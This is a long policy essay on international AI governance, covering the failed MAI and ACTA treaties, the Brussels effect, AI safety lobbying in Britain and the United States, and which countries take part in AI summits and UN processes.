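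Members of the OECD began negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) in 1995. They wanted to free foreign investment from restrictions, and expected other countries to sign the finished text. The 29 governments were unusually similar for a group of that size, and their officials were used to working together, yet the talks collapsed after three and a half years. Henderson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, blames disagreements among the members and a campaign by non-governmental organisations. Henderson, a former head of the OECD's economics department, favoured freer investment and had little patience with the campaigners, which makes his emphasis on the members' own disagreements more credible. The Europeans wanted to limit the reach of American sanctions laws over foreign firms and to make the treaty binding on individual American states, while the United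 States wanted to narrow exceptions for films and other cultural industries. After a draft appeared on the internet in 1997, the campaigners made the treaty an electoral liability. France pulled out in October 1998, complaining that the treaty threatened national sovereignty.

Other accounts also place the main cause inside the rich countries. Neumayer's *Multilateral agreement on investment* (1999) finds that there were many internal disagreements and that civil society played an important role. An analysis on the website of the G8 Research Group in Toronto gives most weight to President Clinton's failure in 1997 to obtain "fast track" authority, which lets a president put a trade deal to Congress for a vote without amendments.

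Exclusion mattered, though less directly than Adan suggests. Eight non-members, including Brazil and Argentina, joined as observers, but only from September 1997. Many businesses had wanted the treaty mainly to open up countries outside the OECD, and according to Henderson they lost interest when it became clear that few of those countries would sign. In February 1998 the trade bulletin SUNS (1998) described a common argument that the OECD countries would settle the terms among themselves and then force developing countries to accept them. Global Policy Forum, which was sympathetic to the campaign, lists governments of poor countries among those whose pressure stopped the treaty.

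Rich countries then took investment rules to the World Trade Organization, where developing countries had a real say. The 2003 meeting in Cancún broke down partly because many of those countries did not want such rules. People who prefer small groups can cite Cancún as evidence that large ones get stuck. For the developing countries, however, inclusion had worked, because it let them stop a treaty they thought would harm them.

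ACTA is a worse fit. Its negotiators, mostly from rich countries, agreed on a text against counterfeit goods and online copyright infringement, but in July 2012 the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The member responsible for the file had warned that its vague wording could endanger civil liberties. According to Jasserand (2012), in *European Parliament*, five of the Parliament's committees had opposed the treaty, including the one on development, and more than two million people had signed a petition against it. Developing countries also disliked the treaty, but they had no vote in the Parliament. Dür and Mateo (2014) trace the defeat to a campaign that a few citizen groups began with few resources.

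Both cases support a different warning from Adan's. A small group of governments may fail to agree, and even if it agrees quickly, it can then lose the support of its own public. ACTA might give safety advocates some encouragement, because it shows that a few campaigners with little money can help defeat a treaty in Europe. They might also worry that other campaigners would do the same to an AI treaty that officials had drafted in private.

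### How rules spread

The best-known account of how one jurisdiction's rules spread worldwide is the Brussels effect, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named in 2012. It requires a market that companies can't afford to leave and a regulator able and willing to be strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as sales to European consumers, so that a company gains nothing by relocating. Lastly, making one version of a product for the whole world must be cheaper for the company than making a special one for Europe. The company then follows the European rule everywhere. Foreign governments sometimes copy the law itself, often with the support of companies that already comply and want their local competitors to face the same costs.

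The spread through companies suits frontier safety quite well. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, a customer in Brazil gets the tested model without Brazil needing its own inspectors. The effect is much weaker for models that developers keep for their own use and for weights already posted online. A company can also switch off some protections outside Europe if they are part of the service around the model rather than the model itself.

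Copying the law is more common and more disputed. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, credit the Brussels effect with making the EU's data protection law a model abroad, and see its AI Act having a similar influence. Chile's AI bill sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and no risk, almost exactly as the EU does, and bills in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico also set rules according to risk. Okolo and Raji cite several critics who expect such borrowing to go wrong in countries with different economies, social norms and capacity for enforcement. A duty to assess a system's risks, for example, does little good if nobody at the regulator can judge the quality of the assessment.

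Foreign ownership makes enforcement harder still. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, warn of exporting "hard-to-implement governance models" and observe that multinational technology companies often make policy at their American headquarters, while regional offices concentrate on sales and operations. A person in Jakarta with a complaint about an algorithm may therefore reach staff who have no power to change it. A law copied from Europe would give that person a formal right, but it would be harder to enforce than in the EU because most other governments can't threaten a company with the loss of such a large market.

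These are good reasons for doubt, but they are mainly predictions about what copied AI laws will do, and most of the bills are too new to test them. Locally designed laws can also lack effective enforcement. Okolo and Raji report that this criticism has been made of a 2023 Kenyan bill that would set up a national robotics and AI society and owes little to the EU's Act. Copying probably does more damage to a country's priorities than to its enforcement. When the African Union wrote its own AI strategy in 2024, it included environmental harm and the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity among its four main groups of risks. A government that copied the European categories might never have discussed either.

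Henderson notes that countries often accept rules they had no part in writing. Mexico joined the world's main trade agreement some 40 years after others had concluded it, and every new EU member adopts all existing EU law. This is a fair reply to Adan's fear that countries left out of the drafting will refuse to join later. But Mexico and the new EU members got access to a rich market in return, and a treaty that mainly restricts what a country may do with AI would have to offer something comparable.

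Adan's own example of successful spread, the OECD's tax deal among more than 130 countries, is also less convincing now. In November 2023, African governments unhappy with the OECD's dominance of tax rules won a vote to start negotiating a rival tax convention at the United Nations. In January 2025, the deal lost its most important member when President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States.

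### Adan's predictions since 2023

Events have borne out Adan's expectation that capabilities would spread, as the short gap between open and closed models shows.

Her prediction of rival coalitions has come partly true. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai. Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia have produced regional texts on AI. These are hardly hostile to the West, though, and the Latin American one follows principles that UNESCO's members had already adopted. Exclusion can't be the only cause, because several Global South governments attended the British summit in 2023 and India hosted a later one. The clearest split of 2026 was among Western governments, over a global oversight body.

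There is less evidence for Adan's claim that early inclusion secures later commitment. One small test is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, which Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped to draft. According to Okolo and Raji, none of the five had signed it by July 2025, ten months after it opened for signature. Governments often take longer than that, so this doesn't refute Adan, but it does show that helping to draft a treaty doesn't guarantee a signature. The frontier safety treaties that advocates want don't exist yet, so nobody can say whether earlier inclusion would make them more popular.

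Anthony and colleagues describe a case from Tanzania, where the government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair. The available algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads and did badly on Tanzanian ones, so the government and a team of researchers labelled local data and trained a new one. People who know local conditions would probably improve rules about how governments use AI. The example is less relevant to testing whether a frontier model can design a pathogen, because that expertise is scarcer and more concentrated.

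Adan's post and the case for exclusive talks both assume that the leading countries want to agree with one another. But the American government has refused to accept any global rules since 2025, and including or excluding Kenya and Brazil would not have changed its mind.

### An order of work

The premises do justify approaching some governments before others. Advocates who fear a catastrophe within a few years should begin with the governments that can inspect or stop the developers closest to causing one. For most advocates that means Washington, and Beijing is also urgent for anyone who can get a hearing there. But if open models are three to seven months behind the leading models and run on ordinary hardware within a year, a plan that leaves other governments until the leading countries have finished negotiating will probably reach them too late. Amodei's proposal, which leaves other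 countries until last, has this problem.

Starting with a few governments doesn't give them a right to decide for everyone else, but many of the advocates' demands don't require that right. If Congress made OpenAI test a model before release, Kenyans might get the model a few months later, but their own government could still make whatever laws it liked. But a worldwide limit on how capable a model anyone may build would decide for Kenyans how much risk to accept and which benefits to give up. The United States has the power to enforce much of such a limit through its companies and chips. It has that power because the industry happened to grow there, and Kenyans never agreed to let Americans make that choice for them. A ban on superintelligence would fail at its purpose if countries could stay out of it, as Mexico stayed out of the trade agreement for 40 years. Advocates who want such a ban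 therefore need other countries' consent much more than those who want American companies to test their models.

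## How advocates lobby, and to whom they answer

Safety advocates influence Western governments in two main ways. Some pay for experts to work inside government offices. Others brief legislators one at a time and press them to take a public position. Critics say both methods leave voters unsure whose interests the advocates serve.

### Paying experts to work in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who understand AI or biotechnology and trains them before their fellowships begin. It pays their salaries even when they work in Congress or a federal agency, which a 1970 law allows nonprofits to do. Fellows work under the host's managers, and many later get a permanent job in the same office or elsewhere in government. Offices welcome the arrangement because they have few technical staff.

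In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI.

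Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms, such as biased systems and misinformation, and towards speculative catastrophes. She also expected licences to entrench the few companies able to obtain them, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

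Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that neither the group nor its funders were trying to make money. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and so help smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, without expecting them to hold any particular worldview.

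Politico established the ties but did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a funder. The licensing theory also fits Anthropic badly, since Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June. The complaint about priorities is more convincing. A funder that pays for the people who answer a senator's questions about AI affects which questions get an expert answer by choosing the subject it funds, even if it gives no orders.

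By about the end of 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper gave a new example of possible influence, in which Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many people in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of Open Philanthropy's work, favour restricting China's access to such chips. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

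Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its hosts decide what fellows do, and that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". Several fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI or against heavy regulation, which gives some support to the claim about fellows. The range of donors is hard to check because nearly half of the money Horizon received from 2022 to 2024 came through funds that do not have to name their donors.

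### From cold emails to a draft bill

ControlAI's method is more visible. An adviser writes to a legislator who has never dealt with the group and asks for a meeting, then uses it to explain the risk of extinction and ask the legislator to sign a short statement. If the legislator signs, ControlAI publishes the name and looks for ways the legislator can speak out or act in Parliament. It advises on debates and amendments, and its website invited any willing MP to "table our bill".

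The campaign's fairly mild statement calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks the British government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. About three full-time advisers began the work in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and recruited 125 supporters, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of those supporters, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

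Debates followed, including one in the Lords on 8 January 2026, which Lord Fairfax opened by warning that there might be only about five years left to protect Britain from superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a second debate, on 29 January, a peer cited the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research before scientists could reach that limit (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Like ControlAI, PauseAI has helped with such debates. The MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

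On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's cyber security bill. Sobel had drafted it with help from ControlAI. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It also mentioned superintelligence, and ControlAI hoped, in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that this would be the word's first legal definition. That autumn, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel was still urging the House of Lords to take up the proposal.

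ControlAI then wrote a whole bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Sobel introduced on 8 September under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. It would make building superintelligence a crime, restrict its "precursors" (the resources and inputs that could contribute to it) and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel told the Commons Britain could not be "truly sovereign" if it allowed such a threat to develop. The Jakarta Post considered this treatment of AI as a security matter the most important part of the campaign, because governments accept economic costs for security reasons that they would otherwise refuse.

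More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the bill, but the government refused. Few backbench bills become law without government support. Ministers did leave room for narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, gives 13 November as the date for the bill's next stage. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, led what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes as the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber.

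At the end of the month Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek international agreement on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wants: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. He did not propose to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and can claim some credit for his attention to the issue. But Burnham pointed to warnings from the AI Security Institute and a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Any of these might have led him to act without the campaign.

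### What 125 signatures show

In their assessment, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, choosing well-known and fairly successful ones that differed in method, size and subject. They looked at how many politicians each had recruited, how quickly, with how many staff and for how demanding a commitment. They concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient they had found and that donors should give it more money.

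Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They declare this conflict of interest. They took their figures for ControlAI from ControlAI itself and let it comment on a draft. They don't say who, if anyone, paid for the work.

Their own numbers support the claim about efficiency better than the claim about speed. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, whereas some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. If the comparison is limited to MPs, ControlAI is no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than two others:

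| Campaign | Aim | MPs recruited | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Big Ask | Climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

The two faster campaigns had advantages. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over 100 staff and persuaded some 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and the MPs only had to sign a parliamentary motion. The People's Pledge had about as many people working on Parliament as ControlAI did, but most voters already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson joined within ten days. ControlAI still recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour, which is impressive because it had to explain an unfamiliar danger to almost everyone it met.

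A politician's signature doesn't show how much they would give up for the cause. Baroness Berger, a leading supporter in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would include both formal recognition of the threat and heavy investment in Britain's own AI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She and an MP who wants to stop frontier development could sign the same statement and later vote against each other. A campaign can also lose much of its support at an election. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 in 2024.

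The figures also don't measure how many signatories would have taken up the subject anyway, after warnings from AI companies and famous scientists. Parliament's actions are the better test. The Big Ask had a government bill within 18 months of its launch and a law after three and a half years. ControlAI had neither by December 2026, two years after it began.

### Bills and elections in the United States

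In its first nine months briefing Congress, ControlAI met 18 members, as well as staff from more than 90 offices, with the equivalent of little more than one full-time person. Miotti says the group has shared with offices of both parties a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. ControlAI also advised on the more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

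Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill's summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This is a lower threshold than surpassing people at everything, and some systems may already be close to it. The bill's pause on advanced AI would cover any system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations). The bill would also require the United States to pursue international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

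Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bill was still in committee in both chambers after the November elections. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

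Far more money went into elections. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, according to federal records reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker* reports that the network's affiliated nonprofit opposes state AI laws and wants Congress to override them.

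A rival, Public First, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, to support candidates who favour more government oversight. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic forbade spending its money on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. So the best-funded campaign for regulation depends heavily on a company that the regulation would cover. This doesn't make its candidates wrong, but voters have reason to ask which rules Anthropic would oppose.

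The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, $21.3 million of it on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. He lost his primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in reserve, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

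Advertisements funded by AI super PACs were often about subjects other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that one praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's movement, while another called a Texas Republican a warrior for it. A voter who saw either one would have learned nothing about AI policy, so the election results are little evidence of whether the public agreed with the groups that paid for the advertisements.

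In November the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours slowing AI down, thinks this is possible for an AI bill. Overturning a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 Republican representatives.

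Wiblin therefore expects Congress to begin with measures that both parties like, such as protecting models from theft and requiring companies to report incidents. It could also question AI companies under oath, or add provisions to the annual defence bill, which presidents hesitate to veto. He doubts that any of this would be enough. He guesses that changing the president's mind, or winning enough votes to override a veto, will take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, and he urges advocates to have legislation ready for that moment. A law drafted in advance may well be better than one written in a panic, but frightened legislators would have little time to hear objections to it.

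### Money, objections and public support

This lobbying has more legitimacy if people can see who pays for it, if those it affects can object, and if the public agrees with its aims. It is weakest on disclosure. ControlAI's website names no donors, and *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026) reports that the small-company accounts it files in Britain omit its income. Its American arm is a type of nonprofit that can legally keep its donors secret. The Guardian and Wired have named Jaan Tallinn as a supporter, but nobody has published how much he gives. ControlAI could fix this by listing its larger donors, which is legal if they consent.

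Tallinn also led an early investment in Anthropic and observes its board meetings. Ji argues that the Sanders-Casar bill would favour Anthropic because the bill's definition covers systems that people could easily modify, and outsiders can modify open models but not Anthropic's. Open models might indeed face greater legal risk. But the bill would also pause Anthropic's work on its most advanced systems and permanently forbid it to build superintelligence, so the bill seems poorly suited to enriching the company's investors.

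Those whom the bills would burden can object. The British government rejected Sobel's bill in public, AI companies have ample access to ministers, and British and American voters can complain to their representatives. Private briefings and advice from fellows are harder to object to, because outsiders may not know about them. MPs don't have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. People in other countries could read the bills too, but would have no vote on a treaty that Britain and the United States designed.

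Polls suggest that the advocates' general position is popular in the United States. Wiblin cites findings that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In another result, 67 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. These figures and the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence make it hard to argue that advocates are imposing a fringe concern on the country.

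Support for safety rules doesn't imply support for every bill that promises safety, though. None of these questions involved weighing a ban against the chance that China would ignore it, or approving 20-year prison sentences. Local votes need even more careful interpretation. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed in November, but these voters worried more about electricity bills and noise than about superintelligence.

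In Britain, at least, industry has far better access to ministers than the advocates do. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the technology department, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers, and that ministers have good reasons to meet companies. But a group with three advisers and about one ministerial meeting has hardly captured the British government. Its small size does not excuse its secrecy about donors, and that secrecy would matter more if the group became as influential as it hopes.

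### Lobbying in another country

ControlAI began in London and now works in Washington, where the law on lobbying is stricter. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organisation that spends more than a modest sum on lobbying Congress must register and then report its spending and subjects every quarter, though it need not list its ordinary donors. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires more detail from anyone who tries to influence American policy at the request of a foreign government, organisation or person. Lobbyists for a private foreign group can usually register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government would be the main beneficiary.

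5Rights, another British group, campaigns for children's safety online. It took the stricter route of registering as a foreign agent, according to Effort's *The UK's War on Anonymity Has Come to America* (2026), but Effort accuses it of leaving out information about its foreign leadership.

Britain requires less of lobbyists. Its lobbying register covers consultants whom clients pay to approach ministers or the most senior civil servants, so a group that lobbies for itself does not have to join. Since July 2025, people who try to influence British politics at the direction of a foreign state have had to sign a separate register, but this does not apply to those who work for a foreign charity, company or billionaire. An American foundation can therefore pay for AI policy work in London without the funding appearing on either register.

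The most specific allegation of foreign influence on a safety group comes from Ji, who wrote on Substack in September that ControlAI had drafted the Sanders bill in London. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026) repeated the charge for conservative readers and asked who was really shaping American policy. On 9 November Ji corrected the claim. ControlAI had written the British bill but only advised on the American one, and Sobel had thanked the group in the Commons. Ji still complains that neither bill's sponsors mentioned ControlAI's role in their press materials.

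ControlAI had already described its part in both bills to TIME and Wired, but does not appear to have answered Ji directly. Neither American law makes it an offence to advise on a bill, and legislators often take such help from companies and charities. Sanders and Casar chose what to put in their bill and answer to American voters for it. They should have named the groups that helped them, particularly one with its headquarters abroad, but failing to do so is much less serious than letting foreigners write American law.

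Other allegations concern opponents of data centres, whom politicians sometimes confuse with safety advocates. In May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, accused Chinese state media and a network of nonprofits funded from Shanghai of stirring up opposition to American AI. Its researcher Sam Lyman told Congress in September that the social media platform X had found about 200,000 suspected fake accounts from China, of which only about 200 had allegedly posted against data centres. IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* reports that Lyman also warned against treating every American opponent as part of a foreign campaign.

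One of the institute's complaints does involve extinction risk. On 29 April Sanders held a panel on the "existential threat of AI" at the Capitol, and the institute describes two of the four speakers as affiliates of the Chinese government. One was Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. Sanders invited them to speak publicly, which is very different from covert influence. Anyone who wants a treaty with China will also have to talk to people close to its government.

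In September, the Justice Department threatened to prosecute critics of AI and data centres if their activities furthered foreign propaganda, according to *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning* (Mills, 2026). A threat that broad could discourage Americans from criticising AI even if no foreigner had paid or instructed them.

If lobbying from abroad is objectionable in itself, so is much of the AI industry's lobbying in Britain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American companies with much to gain or lose from British law, and Google alone has had many more meetings with British ministers than ControlAI.

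## Which countries take part in decisions about AI

The American and British governments take part wherever countries negotiate about AI, but most governments do not. A British campaigner in Washington or an American company in London is therefore at least lobbying a government that is represented. How many governments are absent depends on which negotiations one counts and what one means by taking part.

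### Counting signatures

The most quoted figures come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a United Nations expert advisory body. The body selected seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states were party to each. The initiatives were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, a statement by G7 ministers, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (a group that France and Canada launched), the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and the declarations from the first two AI summits. Seven countries were party to all seven and 118 to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the other 52 states, most of them European, was party to none.

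The figure of seven countries partly reflects which initiatives the advisers counted. The seven are the members of the G7, and only they could have endorsed a G7 statement, so no other country could score more than six. Dropping the G7 statement would not change the figure of 118. But the advisers left out regional agreements, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and many of the 118 had supported these. They also left out Chinese initiatives. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about 40 states, mainly from the Global South, joined workshops for China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and about 100 joined a related group on building AI capacity. So most countries had taken some part in discussions of AI, but not in the ones that rich democracies started.

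Another common but weaker figure appears in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which reports that only six of 40 countries (the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore) had signed all five key declarations on AI safety. The Beijing-based organisation took the figure from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), compiled by a team under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two of the five "declarations" concern military AI, and one is attendance at a meeting rather than a document to sign. South Africa is the only African country among the 40, so the index provides almost no information about Africa. A newer assessment of readiness to govern frontier AI, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), has a similar gap, with only three low- or lower-middle-income countries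 (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) among its 24.

All these counts include endorsement as a form of participation, although a government can endorse a text that others wrote before it arrived. Participation can be divided into three degrees. A government may only have an invitation. It may also shape the agenda, including the choice of subject and the first draft. Or it may be able to amend or block a decision, either because the rules require its agreement or because the decision would be useless without it.

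### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain chose both the guests and the subject for the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the declaration, including China, India and Brazil, but the only African ones were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Even as host, Britain had limited control. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) reports that some British officials wanted other countries to back a British task force that would test new models from around the world. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, instead used the summit to announce a separate American institute.

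At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, an inner circle of ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China signed neither. The summit's most practical result was a set of voluntary safety commitments from companies such as OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, described in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The companies had more power over those commitments than most of the governments present, because only the companies could make them.

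At the Paris summit in February 2025, France added subjects such as jobs and culture to the agenda, and more than 60 countries endorsed the final statement. The United States and Britain refused. Any government may refuse to sign a summit declaration, but a refusal by the United States matters more than one by Kenya, because most frontier developers are based in the United States.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in the Global South, and India used its position as host to emphasise the benefits of AI and how countries share them. Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, an African digital policy group, says African voices were largely absent from the important sessions. The only African heads of state who came were those of Mauritius and Seychelles, while Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo sent ministers. Eleven African countries endorsed the final declaration. Nalwoga suspects that the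 organisers consulted African governments too little or that the agenda did not suit them, and says that African academics, businesses and campaigners also had only a marginal role.

Eleven of Africa's 54 states is a poor result, but it is nearly twice the six that had joined any of the seven initiatives in the UN's sample. Rwanda also co-chaired the summit's working group on human capital, which gave it some influence over the agenda. So the Delhi summit was probably an improvement for Africa, though a smaller one than its slogans about welfare for all suggested. A host in the Global South changes the agenda to suit itself, and India, with its large software industry, has quite different interests from Togo. Nalwoga also mentions obstacles that no host can remove, such as African governments' lack of money to attend repeated meetings and poor coordination among those that do attend. The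 next summit will be in Geneva in 2027.

### The network of safety institutes

The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul leaders' declaration also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, according to UKTIN, Britain's telecoms innovation network. When the institutes' network first met, in San Francisco that November, Kenya was the only African member. The members compare ways of testing models, so a government needs skilled staff to contribute much, and the countries with the best-funded institutes have the most influence over what the network works on.

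This might be a good reason for a small membership if the network included the countries that build frontier AI, but it left out China. Chinese experts have since set up a counterpart, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says they seem genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks and want common international standards. It also expects them to have trouble working with the Americans, partly because the Trump administration has renamed its institute and cares more about AI's opportunities than its dangers. The network is too small to represent the world, and it lacks one of the two countries it most needs.

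### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's advisers proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue open to every country. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the negotiations that followed, which Spain and Costa Rica led. The General Assembly approved both bodies by consensus in August 2025, after compromises that produced what CSIS calls a "minimum common denominator". Consensus tends to produce weak texts because any government can hold one up. This text excludes military AI, and the dialogue meets once a year instead of the two times the advisers wanted.

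Many governments in the Global South wanted states to help shape the panel, while many Western ones wanted independent experts chosen on merit. The result combines both approaches. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and an independent review picked them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026, although the United States voted against it. A Brazilian scientist on such a panel can draw attention to evidence from Brazil but doesn't speak for the Brazilian government.

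The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, are both safety advocates. Bengio also led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, and Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people came from nearly 170 countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, and the organisers promised that developing countries would take part with full standing, "not as observers". This gave the Global South real influence on the agenda. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. In their statements in Geneva, governments repeatedly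 raised universal access to AI.

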